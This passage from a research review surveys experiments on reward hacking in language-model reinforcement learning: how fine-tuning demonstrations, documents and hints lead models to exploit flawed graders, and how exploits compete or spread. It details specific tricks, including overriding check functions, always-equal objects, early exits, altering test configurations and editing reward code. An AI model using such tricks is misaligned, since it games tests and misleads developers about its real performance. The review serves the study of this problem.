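The team fine-tuned on the 15,599 o4-mini solutions that earned the proxy reward. Developers often filter data this way, but the filter also keeps every solution that earns the reward by cheating, which is how the 1.2 percent of cheats got in. After this fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated habitually, and the effect on Qwen3-8B was similar. Neither model had learned to cheat without the fine-tuning. Llama-3.1-8B never learned to cheat, even with the same training.

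When the researchers removed the cheats from the fine-tuning data and repeated the training with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, its cheating rate stayed near zero, so fine-tuning in itself did not cause the cheating. The model solved about 78 percent of problems without cheating, more than under any other remedy they tried.

So few examples may have been enough because o4-mini cheated when it could not find a solution. A model that copied this pattern would cheat mostly on problems where its honest attempts also failed, and a successful cheat gets the largest advantage on those problems. If it cheated at the same 1.2 percent rate, it would produce about three cheats in every training step of 256 rollouts.

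### The share matters more than the number

To test how the share of cheats in the fine-tuning data affects later cheating, Khalifa and colleagues built sets of 2,000 examples, of which 5, 10 or 20 percent were cheats. They trained three small models on each set and then applied the same reinforcement learning. The table gives each model's approximate cheating rate once it levelled off.

| Model | 5% cheats | 10% or 20% cheats |
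|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 80% | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 40% | 45–52% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 19% | 45–52% |

In all three models, cheating took off latest with the 5 percent set. For Llama-3.2-3B, the dose changed only the timing.

The same Llama model had cheated on less than 20 percent of problems after fine-tuning on the larger dataset. That dataset contained about 190 cheats and the 5 percent set contained 100, so the number of cheats cannot explain the difference. The share of cheats can explain it, and so can the number of honest examples, which was about eight times as high in the larger dataset. More honest examples make cheating a smaller part of what the model imitates and improve its arithmetic, which raises the average reward that a cheat has to beat. Khalifa and colleagues contrast their result with earlier research on data poisoning, in which a roughly fixed number of bad examples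 was enough regardless of the dataset's size.

After fine-tuning on data with 5 percent cheats, Qwen2.5-3B's cheating rate levelled off at 19 percent, compared with about 60 percent without fine-tuning. The 1,900 honest solutions apparently discouraged cheating more than the 100 cheats encouraged it. Fine-tuning on contaminated data can therefore make an exploit less common if the starting model was already likely to find it.

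### Which trick the model learned

The fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct almost always cheated by replacing the checking function with one that always returns true, as o4-mini had done. Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which had seen no demonstrations, only ever changed the target number.

In one puzzle, both models had to make 57 from 6, 83, 96 and 10. The 3B model tried three sums, suggested that the problem might contain an error, and changed the target to 175, the result of its last sum. The 7B model also found no solution, then reasoned that overriding the check would guarantee a pass and left the expression empty.

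Changing the target is very close to honest work, because the model has to copy the target into its answer anyway and the exploit requires only one wrong number. Overriding the check requires replacing a whole function that honest solutions don't change. A model that has seen no demonstrations should therefore sample the changed target much more often than the overridden check. The demonstrations made the override common enough for reinforcement learning to strengthen it.

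The two models differ in size as well as in what they had seen, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of what they had seen. A better test would use the 3B models from the dose experiment. If Qwen2.5-3B switched from changing the target to overriding the check after fine-tuning, the demonstrations would be the likely cause.

### Documents and hints that describe exploits

A model can also learn about an exploit without imitating one. In *synthetic document fine-tuning*, researchers train it on artificial articles, papers and blog posts about a subject, written to resemble pretraining text. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) used this method with coding environments from the company's production training. According to *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026),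 Anthropic's researchers ran two versions of the experiment, one in which they trained the model on documents about the exploits and one in which they described the exploits in the prompt.

The environments had three loopholes. A program could return an object that compares as equal to anything, exit with a success code before any test ran, or alter a configuration file that the testing software loads. Models learned to exploit their environments in both versions. Yudelson and Ivanov write in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* that Anthropic reportedly had a very hard time getting Claude to find exploits without documents or hints. If so, the loopholes were available in real training environments, but Claude initially tried them too rarely to learn them easily.

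Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with four open models, Olmo 3 with 7 and 32 billion parameters and GPT-OSS with 20 and 120 billion. They used competitive programming problems with the same three loopholes, excluding any that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve in one try. With about 70,000 documents and no hints, both Olmo models learned to exploit the tests in both of their runs, while neither GPT-OSS model did in either run. When the prompt described the exploits, all four models learned to use them under most settings of the KL penalty, even though the prompt also told them not to. All four also learned to use them with documents and hints together.

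The control runs closed the loopholes, so they did not test whether the models would learn to exploit open ones without documents or hints. The experiment therefore shows that documents alone were not enough for GPT-OSS, but it does not show that Olmo needed them.

Other models have found exploits without such help. Beigi and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct on programming problems from the same source, with the same three loopholes, and showed it only the problem statements. It eventually exploited the tests in about 65 percent of rollouts. Their reward was the fraction of tests passed, so the rollouts in a group seldom all scored zero, which may have kept the policy changing until it found an exploit.

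In one example, at step 40, the model returns an object that compares equal to everything and mistakes it for a correct solution. By step 140, it states that the object does not solve the problem but submits it anyway. A policy can therefore first sample an exploit by mistake, without having been trained on descriptions of it and without any inclination to cheat.

Yudelson and Ivanov trained GPT-OSS 120B and the larger Kimi K2.5 on a varied set of coding environments, also without documents or hints. Both models found their first exploits fairly easily. The researchers had ordered the environments to encourage exploration, and many loopholes were close to normal programming work, such as reading the expected outputs from a file and returning them. GPT-OSS 120B can therefore find exploits, so an inability to find them doesn't explain why it failed to learn from documents in the UK experiment.

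### Knowledge of a trick or willingness to cheat

Earlier data could raise an exploit's starting probability in two ways. Suppose a model thinks of the exploit in a share $k$ of its rollouts and uses it in a share $w$ of those. Leaving aside exploits that it stumbles on by mistake, its starting probability is

$$p_0 = k\,w.$$

Documents or demonstrations may raise $k$ by teaching the model a particular trick, or raise $w$ by making it more willing to cheat.

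If the earlier training data matters because it teaches the model a trick, the model should learn that trick during reinforcement learning but not other loopholes. This should happen even if the data condemned the trick, and data that described no trick should have no effect. If the data instead matters because it makes the model more willing to cheat, the model should also use loopholes that the data never mentioned, and a favourable portrayal of cheating should speed up learning even when the model already knows the trick.

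Before reinforcement learning, Golechha and colleagues separately measured whether models knew about the exploits and whether they used them. When asked general questions about reward hacking, models trained on the documents mentioned one of the three exploits 25 to 30 percent of the time, compared with 0 to 7 percent for the original models. But when the same models wrote code with no description of the exploits in the prompt, they used the exploits extremely rarely. GPT-OSS may have failed to learn to use the exploits because it almost never tried one, even though it knew about them.

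A further test casts doubt on that explanation. When the prompt did describe the exploits, the documents made the GPT-OSS models more likely to use them but generally didn't change how often Olmo did. Yet the GPT-OSS models were the ones that later failed to learn from the documents alone.

Changing a model's willingness to exploit while holding its knowledge fixed gives a clearer result. Golechha and colleagues described the exploits to Olmo 7B in the prompt and varied only the closing instruction. The model learned to exploit the tests under all six versions, but earliest when the instruction encouraged hacking. In Prime Intellect's experiment with the word "silver", a prohibition instead sped up learning, perhaps by introducing the idea of metals. Olmo's prompt already described the exploits in every version, so a prohibition introduced no new idea.

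Hu, Wright and colleagues, in *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, report preliminary work at Anthropic that changed a small Claude model's willingness to exploit its reward by training it on documents. One set of documents portrayed Claude as always exploiting its reward, and the other portrayed it as never doing so. Neither set contained demonstrations of reward hacking. On tasks that tempted the model to cut corners, it did so 4.1 percent of the time before this training, 7.2 percent after training on the first set and 2.9 percent after training on the second.

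They also gave the model programming problems and the grading code, whose comments explained how a program could overwrite the test. Every version of the model therefore had the same information about the exploit. The table shows the rates after brief training on answer format.

| Documents | Attempts to overwrite the test | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.02% | none |
| Claude never exploits its reward | 0.01% | none |
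| Claude always exploits its reward | 0.09% | 0.03% |

Even these tiny rates could matter in reinforcement learning. At 256 rollouts per step, a success rate of 0.03 percent gives one rewarded exploit about every 13 steps.

Realistic further training removed the effect on test overwriting, bringing attempts down to about zero. In a separate experiment, the models also reasoned very little about how to earn reward after ordinary fine-tuning. Hu and colleagues then trained them in an exploitable environment. Exploiting increased in all of them, but reasoning about reward increased much more in the model trained on the favourable documents. Training on documents can thus have an effect that becomes visible only once reinforcement learning rewards the behaviour.

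*Shallow Beliefs* (Jose and Stastny, 2026) tested how documents that approve of reward hacking affect later reinforcement learning. Jose and Stastny trained Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as a helpful way to find flaws in training environments. The reinforcement learning used 103 programming problems with deliberately incorrect tests, so honest solutions could not compete with exploits. A program could pass by exiting early or by returning the expected outputs. In nearly every run with the documents, the model was exploiting the tests within 10 to 15 steps. Without the documents, it took longer and did not always learn to exploit them.

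The researchers attribute the effect to both the knowledge and the approval in the documents. Approval probably mattered more, because the prompt in every run already explained both exploits with example code. To separate the two fully, the researchers would need a third group of documents that described the same exploits without approving of them.

The informal *Research note on negated reward hacking* comes close to making this comparison. It describes training Qwen3-30B-A3B on documents about exploits. In one version, each document began and ended with a warning that its contents were false. Both versions taught the model about the exploits and led to similar amounts of exploiting during reinforcement learning. Without training on the documents, the model did not exploit the tests. The warnings denied that the documents were true but did not say that exploiting was wrong, so the result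 does not show that approval is irrelevant.

The form of the exploit is more informative. The documents described tricks such as the always-equal object and the early exit, but the model mostly wrote a table of the expected answers instead. In one rollout it wrote that it didn't need to override the comparison because matching the expected values would pass. Knowledge of a particular trick cannot explain this choice. The documents may have made the model more inclined to treat passing the tests as the whole task, and it then used the easiest method available.

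However, there were only two runs of each kind. The runs without documents also used most of their steps learning to write short, correctly formatted answers, so some of the difference may come from how much of each run the model worked on the programming problems.

Demonstrations also affected behavior beyond the trick they showed. Khalifa and colleagues trained three models on Countdown-Code with fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, then gave them ordinary programming problems from the HumanEval benchmark. Among solutions that passed the visible tests, the share that hard-coded answers rose from 3 to 38 percent for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 4 to 41 percent for Qwen2.5-Coder-7B. They conclude that the models had learned a general disposition to exploit proxy rewards. When they penalized cheating during reinforcement learning, the 7B model's rate on HumanEval fell to 15 percent, so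 reinforcement learning that rewarded cheating accounted for much of the increase.

They say that the exploit changed from overriding the check to hard-coding answers, but their measurement could detect only hard-coding. It counted a solution as cheating only if it copied values from the visible tests or returned fixed answers chosen to pass them. The models could also edit the test file, and the measurement would not have counted exploits of that kind. The increase in hard-coding is good evidence that cheating spread to a second exploit, but it does not show that the models stopped using the first.

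Cheating can also depend on the prompt used in training. Khalifa and colleagues trained two Qwen models with prompts that included a sentence describing the loophole, and both models cheated on nearly every problem. When the researchers removed the sentence after training, the cheating almost disappeared. The models still had whatever they had learned about the loophole, but that knowledge alone was not enough to keep them cheating.

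The experiments suggest that knowing about an exploit and being willing to use it both raise its starting probability, and that different kinds of data affect knowledge and willingness to different degrees. Demonstrations seem to steer the policy towards a particular trick when that trick is available. Documents about how AI systems behave can change willingness without teaching any trick. Knowledge still matters most for exploits that a model would almost never think of on its own. None of these studies varied knowledge and willingness independently in a full reinforcement learning run. A suitable experiment would use four sets of documents, with or without a description of the exploit and with or without approval of cheating. It would also offer a second loophole that none of the documents mentioned.

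### Differences between model families

In the Countdown-Code results, neither size nor specialization consistently predicts which models learned to cheat. Without fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct learned to cheat and its 7B counterpart did not. The pattern reversed among the models specialized for code, where the 7B version learned to cheat and the 3B version did not.

The highest cheating rates after fine-tuning were in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and Khalifa and colleagues suggest that capacity is one reason. But they updated all the parameters of the smaller models, while they trained the larger ones with LoRA, which trains a small set of added parameters and leaves the originals fixed. This difference could also have affected how readily the models learned the cheats.

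The use of LoRA cannot explain why Llama-3.1-8B stayed honest, since the Qwen models of similar size also used it. The Llama family doesn't seem to resist cheating in general either, because Llama-3.2-3B reached a cheating rate of about 80 percent in the dose experiment. That experiment did not include the 8B model, so a larger share of cheats might have changed its behaviour too. The researchers suggest that differences in pretraining or later training explain the result, but they did not test this.

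GPT-OSS is even harder to explain. In the UK experiment, the Olmo models started from checkpoints with no assistant training, while the GPT-OSS models had already been through OpenAI's assistant training, which may have made them less inclined to exploit tests. But a low inclination to cheat in general is an unlikely explanation, because GPT-OSS 120B learned exploits easily in Yudelson and Ivanov's environments. In EleutherAI's experiment, GPT-OSS 20B also used exploits without being asked far more often than Qwen 3 32B did. GPT-OSS may instead have had a very low starting probability of using the three exploits available in the UK environments.

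Model families also differ in which exploits they use most. In one of Yudelson and Ivanov's environments, GPT-OSS most often overwrote the tests or read the expected outputs, and its reasoning commonly included statements that it could cheat. Kimi most often hard-coded the expected outputs, and its responses never included a statement that it was cheating. Kimi also started with a weaker tendency to exploit and was harder to train.

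Measuring each exploit's starting probability in each model would be a first step towards explaining these differences, but would take far more samples than researchers usually draw. Two models can both have cheating rates "near zero" even if one cheats once in 1,000 rollouts and the other once in 100,000. At 256 rollouts per step, the first would cheat about once every 4 steps and the second about once every 390.

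## Experiments that offer several types of exploit

When a study makes several exploits available to the same model under the same training method, differences in model or training method cannot explain why the model learns one exploit before another. Such a study can also test whether learning one exploit makes the next easier or harder to learn.

### A library of 26 coding exploits

EleutherAI's library has a separate flawed grader for each of its 26 exploit types, along with a secure grader that is meant to accept only correct programs. Each problem statement contains a hint from which a model could in principle work out the exploit. The hint is written to look like a specification, log or error message.

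The group first tried reinforcement learning on Qwen 3 models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. It varied the mix of exploit types and the training settings, and in some runs gave the model feedback and a second attempt. The models learned exploits slowly or not at all unless the prompt asked them to look for exploits. In one run, the gap between the flawed and secure graders' rewards grew about a fifth as fast as the reward itself, and part of that gap came from honest programs with bugs.

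The design may have contributed to this result. With about 750 problems and 26 exploit types, each exploit worked on only about 29 problems on average. An exploit that appeared in 1 percent of attempts at those problems would make up about 0.04 percent of all rollouts. In Deng and colleagues' test-replacement experiments, the same trick worked on every problem, so each success reinforced a behaviour the model could use on all of them.

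EleutherAI then fine-tuned GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen 3 32B on half of the exploit types. The training carried over to the other half, but GPT-OSS 20B used those exploits unprompted far more often than Qwen 3 32B did. The training set of only 371 examples mostly made the models more reliable at exploits they could already find on request. One exception was replacing the grader's comparison functions with fakes, which both models managed only after fine-tuning.

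### Which exploits appeared later

In a follow-up, EleutherAI fine-tuned GPT-OSS 20B on one set of exploit types and measured how often the model used types that were not in its training data. The group used fine-tuning because it was cheaper and more predictable than reinforcement learning. The table compares the overall exploit rate with the rate for the four types that appeared last. The checkpoint numbers correspond roughly to training steps.

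| Checkpoint | All tested types | Four late types |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.03% | 0 |
| 6 | 0.30% | 0 |
| 15 | 0.45% | 0 |
| 25 | 1.1% | 0.10% |
| 44 | 6.6% | 4.0% |
| 76 | 35% | 33% |
| 100 | 44% | 39% |
| 228 | 61% | 44% |

At the first checkpoint, two types of exploit each appeared once in about 10,000 attempts. The first requires the program to include a particular string in a comment. The second requires it to accept the expected answer from the grader as an extra argument and return it.

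Three of the four late types require more knowledge of how Python works, because the program has to import a helper module that holds the expected answer, search the grader's local variables, or install a tracing function that reads them. The fourth requires only a validation function that always returns true, so complexity does not fully explain the order. EleutherAI also describes the pattern as not completely clear-cut.

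The late exploits may have been possible early in training even though the table shows zeros for them. The group sampled 64 attempts at the early checkpoints for each of the 62 problems that the four types covered, or about 4,000 in all. Finding no exploits in 4,000 attempts is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.08 percent.

The late types had nearly caught up by checkpoint 76. Under reinforcement learning, an exploit this rare might have taken much longer to spread, because the policy would first have had to sample it and earn reward. Fine-tuning examples keep pushing the model towards exploiting whether or not it has produced an exploit itself. The experiment is therefore better evidence about which exploits a model learns easily than about when reinforcement learning would make them common.

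### From accidental to deliberate exploits

EleutherAI also searched the model's reasoning for words such as "exploit", "cheat" and "bypass". No such word appeared in the reasoning for three of the four successful exploits at checkpoint 6, 35 of 56 at checkpoint 15, and 32 of 192 at checkpoint 44. When these words did appear, the first one came a median of 74 percent of the way through the reasoning at checkpoint 15 and 41 percent at checkpoint 44. Early exploits mostly looked like ordinary attempts that happened to produce exploiting code, while later ones more often followed from a stated plan.

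Four exploits are too few to establish a rate, and a word search misses any plan that uses other words. The mix of exploit types also changed during training. If the later types need more planning, part of the shift could come from the change in mix rather than from a change in how the model arrives at any one type.

A second measurement supports the accidental reading. The group fine-tuned a copy of the model to exploit, then used the opening words of that copy's reasoning to start the original model's reasoning. At the first checkpoint, five words raised the exploit rate from 0.03 to 4.1 percent, and 100 words raised it to 18.6 percent. The group estimated how often the model would exploit this way unaided, weighting each success by the chance that the model would have written the opening words itself. Through checkpoint 15, these estimates were 100 to 100,000 times lower than the measured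 exploit rate. Most early exploits apparently arose some other way, although the estimate could have missed more likely wordings of the same plan.

Even after 100 words of reasoning aimed at an exploit, more than 80 percent of attempts failed as exploits. This also qualifies the idea that a model that has started to plan an exploit will nearly always complete it.

The trend in the estimates over the first few checkpoints was more useful than their size. It perfectly separated the exploit types that later passed 10 percent from those that did not. But there were only 16 cases, and eight of the ten that did not pass 10 percent came from models that had not trained on exploits, which made the task much easier than predicting the outcome of a single reinforcement learning run.

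Beigi and colleagues found a similar shift under reinforcement learning with a better-controlled measurement. They gave successive checkpoints of Qwen2.5-Coder-14B-Instruct the same set of programs that used exploits and classified how the model reasoned about them.

| Training step | Treats the program as correct | Acknowledges that it is incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 82% | 11% |
| 80 | 53% | 34% |
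| 200 | 14% | 74% |

The programs stayed the same, so a changing mix of exploits cannot explain this result. The model became more likely to recognize an exploit as a failure to do the task, even as training made it more likely to submit one.

If models often find their first exploits by accident, the initial probability of an exploit depends largely on how similar it is to ordinary work. A model can write a program that returns hard-coded answers because it solved the problem poorly, but it is unlikely to write one that searches the grader's variables by mistake. A general willingness to cheat may matter more for exploits that are hard to stumble into.

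### What the model learned before it exploited

The experiment by Beigi and colleagues offered three exploits from the start: the always-equal object, the early exit and the altered configuration file. The researchers counted a program as an exploit if it passed at least 80 percent of the flawed tests and less than 10 percent of the complete ones. Sustained exploiting began when such programs made up at least 25 percent of rollouts in two consecutive evaluations.

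At each checkpoint, the researchers also gave the model a fixed set of programs and asked whether each one solved the task, whether a limited test suite would accept it, and whether there was a specific way for it to pass the tests without solving the task. Two other language models graded the answers. The model's ability to answer the first question passed the researchers' threshold of 0.25 at about step 27, the second at about step 47, and the third at about step 103. Sustained exploiting began at about step 164.

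The order is plausible, since explaining an exploit requires some idea of what the grader checks. But the three scales may not be equally demanding, because a high score on the third question required a specific working mechanism, while the first required only a clear judgment about correctness. The questions also prompted the model to think about weaknesses in the tests, so the scores measure what it could explain when asked, not whether it was already considering exploits while writing programs.

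The scores nevertheless predicted later exploiting better than the current exploit rate alone did. Among checkpoints where exploits made up less than 5 percent of rollouts, the exploit rate 20 steps later was 5 percent for those with a low combined score and 37 percent for those with a high one. A model with a low exploit rate may therefore not have worked out the grader, or it may be about to exploit it.

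Honest performance peaked at about the time exploit reasoning emerged. The share of programs passing the complete tests reached 49 percent near step 100 and later fell to 12 percent. In between, the model wrote more programs that passed the flawed tests but only some of the complete tests. It seems to have drifted towards the weaker standard of the flawed tests before it adopted outright exploits.

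The researchers tested whether these abilities contributed to exploiting by removing the patterns of internal activity associated with them. The exploit rate fell by 26 percentage points, while accuracy on coding problems without a grader fell only from 61 to 59 percent. Partly correct programs also became less common and ordinary failures more common, so the intervention affected more than exploits.

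In these runs, the final exploit rate depended more on model size than on model family. It was 8 percent for a Qwen2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters, 48 percent at 7 billion and 65 percent at 14 billion. Qwen2.5, OLMo and Llama 3 models with 7 to 8 billion parameters all ended between 45 and 50 percent. Khalifa and colleagues, by contrast, found large differences between families. The results may differ because partial credit for each test passed kept all the models in these runs learning.

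### Closing some of the routes

At about step 180, when exploits made up 40 percent of rollouts, Beigi and colleagues made several copies of the model and continued training each under a different grader. For three of the copies, the grader blocked two of the three exploits. After 60 more steps, these three copies were heavily using whichever exploit remained.

| Exploit left open | Frequency after 60 steps |
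|---|---|
| Object that equals anything | 61% |
| Altered configuration file | 54% |
| Early exit | 49% |

In each copy, the remaining exploit accounted for 85 to 91 percent of all exploits. The model got better at explaining that exploit 12 to 17 steps before it began using it more often.

The theory of competition predicts this kind of displacement even if the model learns nothing new about exploits. Suppose that each rollout earns either 1 or 0, and that 30 percent earn reward honestly and another 40 percent earn it through three exploits, one of which accounts for only 1 percent of all rollouts. A successful exploit then has a normalized advantage of about 0.65. Closing the two more common exploits cuts the rewarded share from 70 to 31 percent and leaves the rare one as the main alternative to honest work. Its advantage rises to about 1.5, so each success is reinforced more strongly.

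In another copy, the researchers switched to the complete tests. The exploit rate fell from 40 to 6 percent within 20 steps and then to 3 percent. The model's ability to explain exploits hardly changed. After 80 steps, they restored the flawed grader, and sustained exploiting returned in 22 steps, compared with 164 in the original run.

They attribute the rapid return to the ability that had survived honest training. But the comparison exaggerates the effect, because exploits still made up 3 percent of rollouts when the flawed grader came back. Exploits were probably much rarer at the start of the original run, and a higher starting frequency alone would make them spread sooner. Comparing the 22 steps with the time the original run took to go from 3 to 25 percent would separate the two explanations. Either way, honest training did not return the model to its original state.

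Random rewards reduced the exploit rate to between 4 and 7 percent and returned the model's ability to explain exploits to about its original level. Honest training, by contrast, discouraged the model from using exploits without removing its ability to explain them, perhaps because judging whether a program will pass the tests is also useful for honest work.

### How one exploit can starve another

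When several exploits work on the same problem, each rollout usually uses only one. Suppose exploit B appears in 1 percent of rollouts before exploit A spreads to 95 percent. If everything else shrinks in proportion, B falls to about 0.05 percent. At 256 rollouts per step, the policy goes from sampling B two or three times per step to sampling it about once every eight steps. The spread of A also raises the average reward in each group, so if both exploits always succeed, a rollout that uses B scores barely above that average.

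Exploits that work on different problems can also hinder each other. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) analysed this effect for skills in general. In its simplest example, a policy must take opposite actions in two situations. The policy has separate parameters for each situation and one shared parameter that favours the same action in both. Learning either skill moves the shared parameter in a direction that harms the other.

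Let $J_1$ and $J_2$ be the success rates in the two situations, and let $v_k = J_k(1-J_k)$, which is largest when a skill succeeds half the time. With the learning rate set to 1, the first success rate changes as

$$\frac{dJ_1}{dt} = 2v_1^2 - v_1 v_2.$$

The first term is the growth law for a single rare exploit under the ordinary gradient. The second is the reduction from learning the other skill at the same time. The first skill gets worse whenever $v_2$ is more than twice $v_1$. If the first skill's success rate is 5 percent, this happens while the other skill's is between about 11 and 89 percent.

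Suppose the skills start at 5 and 20 percent. In a numerical solution of the equations, the weaker skill first falls to about 0.8 percent while the stronger one improves. It then recovers, but takes more than ten times as long to reach 50 percent as it would without the other skill. The policy eventually learns both, but someone who stopped training during the plateau could conclude that it was unable to learn the weaker one.

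Schaul and colleagues call this *ray interference* because a plot of the learning paths resembles a ray fish. It occurs only when learning one skill harms the other and a skill that the policy performs badly generates little useful training data. Supervised learning does not meet the second condition, because the model keeps receiving examples however badly it performs. In their example, supervised learning had no plateaus for this reason, even though the skills still interfered. For the same reason, EleutherAI's fine-tuning experiment could not show how strongly its exploits would compete under reinforcement learning.

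Simulations with more skills produced more plateaus. With eight competing skills, the policy typically learned a few at first and then the rest one at a time, and each plateau lasted much longer than the one before. By analogy, in a training environment with many loopholes, some exploits could remain rare mainly because others are still becoming more common. However, the researchers note that plateaus do not always occur in deep reinforcement learning, and that learning one skill can help with learning another.

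### Interference in language models

Experiments on mathematics problems suggest that interference also affects language models. In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on hard problems that it had failed in all 128 attempts. They then added an equal number of problems that it solved about 30 percent of the time. The mixture sped up early progress on the hard problems, but progress soon stalled, and the model ended up solving fewer of them than when it trained on the hard problems alone.

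They also trained the model on just one hard problem and one easy one. When the two were unrelated, the model learned the easy problem quickly but took much longer to learn the hard one than it did when trained on the hard one alone. A related easy problem caused less delay. If exploits behave the same way, an easy loophole should delay the learning of a difficult one most when the two have little in common.

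Nguyen, La and colleagues measured the side effects of training more directly in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025). As their models learned to solve some problems, the probability of correct solutions to others fell. After about 300 steps, the trained model solved fewer problems than the starting model when given 256 attempts at each, the same pattern Yue and colleagues found.

In one example, Qwen2.5-Math models sometimes solve problems by writing code and sometimes by reasoning in ordinary language. Ordinary language was initially more accurate on the training problems, while code was more accurate on a separate benchmark, Minerva. During training, the model gradually stopped using code, even on Minerva. A behaviour can therefore disappear from the problems where it works best because another behaviour gets more reward on other problems. An exploit that works on only a few training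 problems could be lost in the same way.

Nguyen and colleagues reduced the effect by training only on problems where the model's most likely answer was wrong, and by penalizing it for forgetting what the starting model could do. With these changes, the 1.5-billion-parameter model solved 68.8 percent of Minerva problems within 256 attempts, compared with 65.1 percent after ordinary training and 70.7 percent for the starting model. If the grader is flawed, such methods might also preserve rare exploits.

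*The Unlearnability Phenomenon in RLVR for Language Models* (2026), however, compared the updates that correct and incorrect rollouts would produce and found little interference, whether the rollouts came from the same problem or from the whole batch. Nguyen and colleagues instead tracked the probability of earlier correct solutions over many updates. Small effects could build up over hundreds of steps without being obvious in a comparison of individual updates. None of these studies involved exploits, so they show that interference is possible but not how strong it would be between two loopholes.

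### When a better exploit can overtake

In experiments with flawed AI judges, later exploits overtook the first one to spread when the judge accepted them more often and the policy still sampled them. The theory has the same two conditions, but the ordinary gradient adds a third, which concerns how often other attempts fail.

Suppose that exploit A already dominates, exploit B has a higher expected reward, and the remaining rollouts fail. From the analysis of Mei and Osband, B's logit rises faster than A's only if

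$$\frac{\pi(B)}{\pi(\text{failure})} \;\ge\; \frac{r_A - r_{\text{failure}}}{2\,(r_B - r_A)}.$$

If the grader accepts A 60 percent of the time, B 90 percent and failures never, the right-hand side is 1, so B has to be at least as common as failures. If it instead accepts A 85 percent of the time and B still 90 percent, B has to be at least 8.5 times as common as failures. A small advantage is therefore often not enough for a rare exploit to overtake a common one. As failures become rarer, the condition is easier to meet, and B may begin to gain.

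Under the natural gradient, B gains on A from the start, regardless of the failure rate. If A is accepted 60 percent of the time and B 90 percent, and B starts out 1,000 times rarer, the two become equally likely after about $23/\eta$ units of time. But this calculation assumes that the policy never stops sampling B. At 256 rollouts per step, an exploit with a probability of one in 10,000 appears about once every 39 steps, so a run may well end before B has had many chances to earn reward.

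### When one exploit makes another easier

Under the same equations, one exploit could help another. If the shared parameter favours both skills, the second term in the equation becomes positive, and a rare skill grows in proportion to its probability rather than to the square of it. For a skill with a 0.1 percent success rate, help from a related skill with a 30 percent success rate produces growth about 100 times as fast as the rare skill's own successes do.

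In this model, raising the probability of an easy skill from 1 to 99 percent multiplies the odds of a rare one by about 100 if the shared parameter helps both, and divides them by about 100 if it helps one and hurts the other. An exploit that began at one in 1,000 would end up at about 9 percent in the first case and one in 100,000 in the second. The exact numbers depend on how much the two skills share, but whether learning the easy skill helps or hurts the rare one could matter more than a tenfold difference in starting probability.

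*Sycophancy to Subterfuge* (Denison, MacDiarmid et al., 2024) provided the best-known early evidence that learning some exploits can make a model more likely to use others. The researchers trained language models on a series of tasks that allowed increasingly serious exploits. The first task rewarded flattering the user's opinions, and later ones rewarded falsely marking items on a checklist as complete. Some of the trained models then edited the code that calculated their own reward in a final task they had never been trained on.

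This happened in less than 1 percent of trials, according to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review of such experiments. Neither retraining the models not to exploit the earlier tasks nor training them to be harmless eliminated the behaviour. The review describes the result as concerning but notes that such a sequence of exploitable tasks may not arise in ordinary training.

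McKee-Reid, Sträter and colleagues (2024), in *Honesty to Subterfuge*, repeated the experiment on a small scale with GPT-4o-mini, which had already had safety training. They used *expert iteration*, which samples attempts at a task, keeps the successful ones and fine-tunes the model on them before moving to the next task. With this method, the model never edited its reward code in three runs. Two of the runs stopped after the second task because the model produced fewer than ten successful exploits of the third. Training on the earlier exploits had not made the next one likely enough for the runs to continue.

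When generating training examples, they then let the model see its score, reflect and try again, up to five times in a row. With the same budget of generated text, the model later edited its reward code in two of the three runs, though still very rarely. It did so on its first attempt, without reflecting.

Reflection helped by making rare exploits easier to sample. In one checklist task, GPT-4o-mini never found the exploit in 10,000 independent attempts but found it in 2 percent of trials when it could reflect and retry. The most successful of the other models tested found it in 97 percent. But reflection alone did not lead the untrained GPT-4o or GPT-4o-mini to edit the reward code. The model edited the code only after training on easier exploits was combined with reflection, which suggests that both contributed. This is tentative because each method was run only three times.

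In this design, only an exploit could earn a high reward on the tasks, so every example in the fine-tuning data was an exploit. In ordinary training, the data would also include honest solutions, which could weaken any general habit of exploiting.

Later experiments found larger effects between less similar exploits. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) trained a model to exploit one kind of reward and tested it on others. Training on coding exploits raised the rate of sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear, from 36.2 to 58.7 percent, and training on sycophancy raised the rate of coding exploits from 4.2 to 28.3 percent. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) describes an experiment by Taylor and colleagues in which training on low-stakes exploits led a model to use new ones. Khalifa and colleagues similarly found that overriding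 a test led to hard-coding on other problems.

The paper on auditing concludes that experience with exploits "compounds rather than competes", but its tests do not rule out competition. A coding task and a request for an opinion are separate prompts, so a model can exploit both without choosing between them. Competition is most likely when two exploits are available on the same problem, as in the experiment by Beigi and colleagues.

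Similarity between tasks probably affects how far a habit of exploiting spreads. Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner (2026), in *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models*, compared four pairs of open models before and after training that included reinforcement learning for reasoning. The trained models exploited flaws in their tasks between 32 and 170 percent more often. The average increase was 301 percent in coding tasks and 43 percent in other tasks, such as recording sales or sorting email. Much of the training used mathematics and coding problems. The comparison does not show which exploits, if any, that training had rewarded, and some of the earlier models could not complete the more complicated tasks at all.

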